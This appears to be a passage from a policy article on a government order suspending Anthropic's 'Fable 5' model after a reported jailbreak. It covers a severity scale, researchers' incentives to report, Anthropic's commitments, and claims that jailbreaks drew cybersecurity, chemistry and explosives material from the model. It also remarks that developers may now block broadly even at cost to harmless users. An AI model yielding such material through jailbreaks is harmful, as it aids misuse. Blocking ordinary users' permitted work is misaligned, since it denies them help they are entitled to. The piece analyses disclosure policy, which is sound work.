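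| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked one routine kind of task | Moderate, because it worked on several vulnerabilities in different code |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because the researchers did several steps by hand | Moderate, because the prompting took little skill |
| Discoverability | Low while Amazon kept it private | High, because it was simple and soon became public |
| Level | CJS-0 (informational) | Probably CJS-1 or CJS-2 (low or medium) |

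The jailbreak is rated CJS-0 if it scores zero on capability gain. Any score above zero, even a slight one, makes the other three axes count, and discoverability then adds a lot to the rating. Anthropic itself raised the discoverability score when it outlined the technique in its public statement on 12 June.

The jailbreak does not come near CJS-4, the critical level, on either reading. A high rating, CJS-3, would be plausible if the technique had unlocked Mythos-level searches for unknown vulnerabilities, but the government has published no evidence that it did. On the public evidence, the jailbreak warranted a quick fix but not the model's withdrawal.

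### Whether the next researcher will report

A researcher who relies on a model has a reason to keep quiet if a report could lead the government to ban it. Suppose a security consultant expects $10,000 for reporting a jailbreak and would lose $100,000 of work if a ban made the model unavailable for three weeks. Reporting would be financially worthwhile only if the chance of a ban were below 10%. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched", and that others were sorry they never got to use Fable 5.

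For most researchers, the chance that reporting a jailbreak leads to a ban is far below 10%. None of the eleven earlier techniques that 0DIN counted against Fable 5 is known to have led to an order. Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have got useful material on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the model, more subjects than Amazon's report covered. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, and the model stayed online. Amazon may have had better evidence, but its chief executive could also reach the Treasury Secretary the same day. The hospital engineer in the opening example can't do that, so she can report her jailbreak to the developer without worrying much about a ban.

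Large companies face a different choice, because their reports can plausibly lead to a ban. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, which makes its warning more credible. A competitor with the same finding would benefit from a ban and might go straight to the government. Officials can't easily judge a company's motives, but they can have CAISI repeat the test on weaker models before they act. In this case, that would have taken days and given both sides evidence to argue about.

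A researcher who reports a serious finding to a developer and gets no answer could also reasonably conclude that a government official would get a faster response. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automatic reply, while the government's order against Anthropic led to a new classifier within 18 days. However, the official might respond with a ban when the researcher only wanted a fix.

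Researchers who want a model fixed but not banned have good reason to report problems sooner. A model is easiest to fix before customers depend on it, and a quick private report gives the developer a chance to act before someone else who finds the problem contacts the government. Including results from the same test on weaker models would also help officials who later see the report judge how much the finding adds to what those models can already do. Someone whose business depends on the model may still delay reporting or not report at all.

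The case has also changed developers' incentives, because disputing the severity of a finding now looks riskier than blocking it at once, even if the block inconveniences many harmless users. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models, as Nolan reported. Anthropic instead promised more openness, but it did so while its models were offline and the government controlled their return.

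Nobody appears to have measured whether reports to developers or to the government rose or fell after June. Most likely, well-connected companies will take more findings to the government, while most individual researchers will carry on as before. HackerOne's records of reports about Fable 5 could eventually help test this, but Anthropic opened that programme only when the model returned, so the records have no earlier period for comparison.

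### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic made more specific commitments. When a new model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, the company will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It also promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to provide computing power for government research. These promises extend nearly two years of cooperation, including tests of Fable 5 before its release. That cooperation didn't prevent the suspension, so early access alone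 may not prevent another. It would help more if the two sides also agreed in advance which findings justify withdrawing a model.

Outsiders can see some results from Anthropic's promises. Anthropic opened the HackerOne programme and published the draft severity scale within about two weeks of the announcement, and it used the scale's four axes when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. There is much less evidence about the round-the-clock monitoring team and early government access. Anthropic appears not to have published how quickly the team responds to reports, or what officials found in any model they tested under the new arrangement.

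Developers also face pressure to give the government early access to their models. Under the June executive order, they can do so voluntarily up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers don't provide early access.
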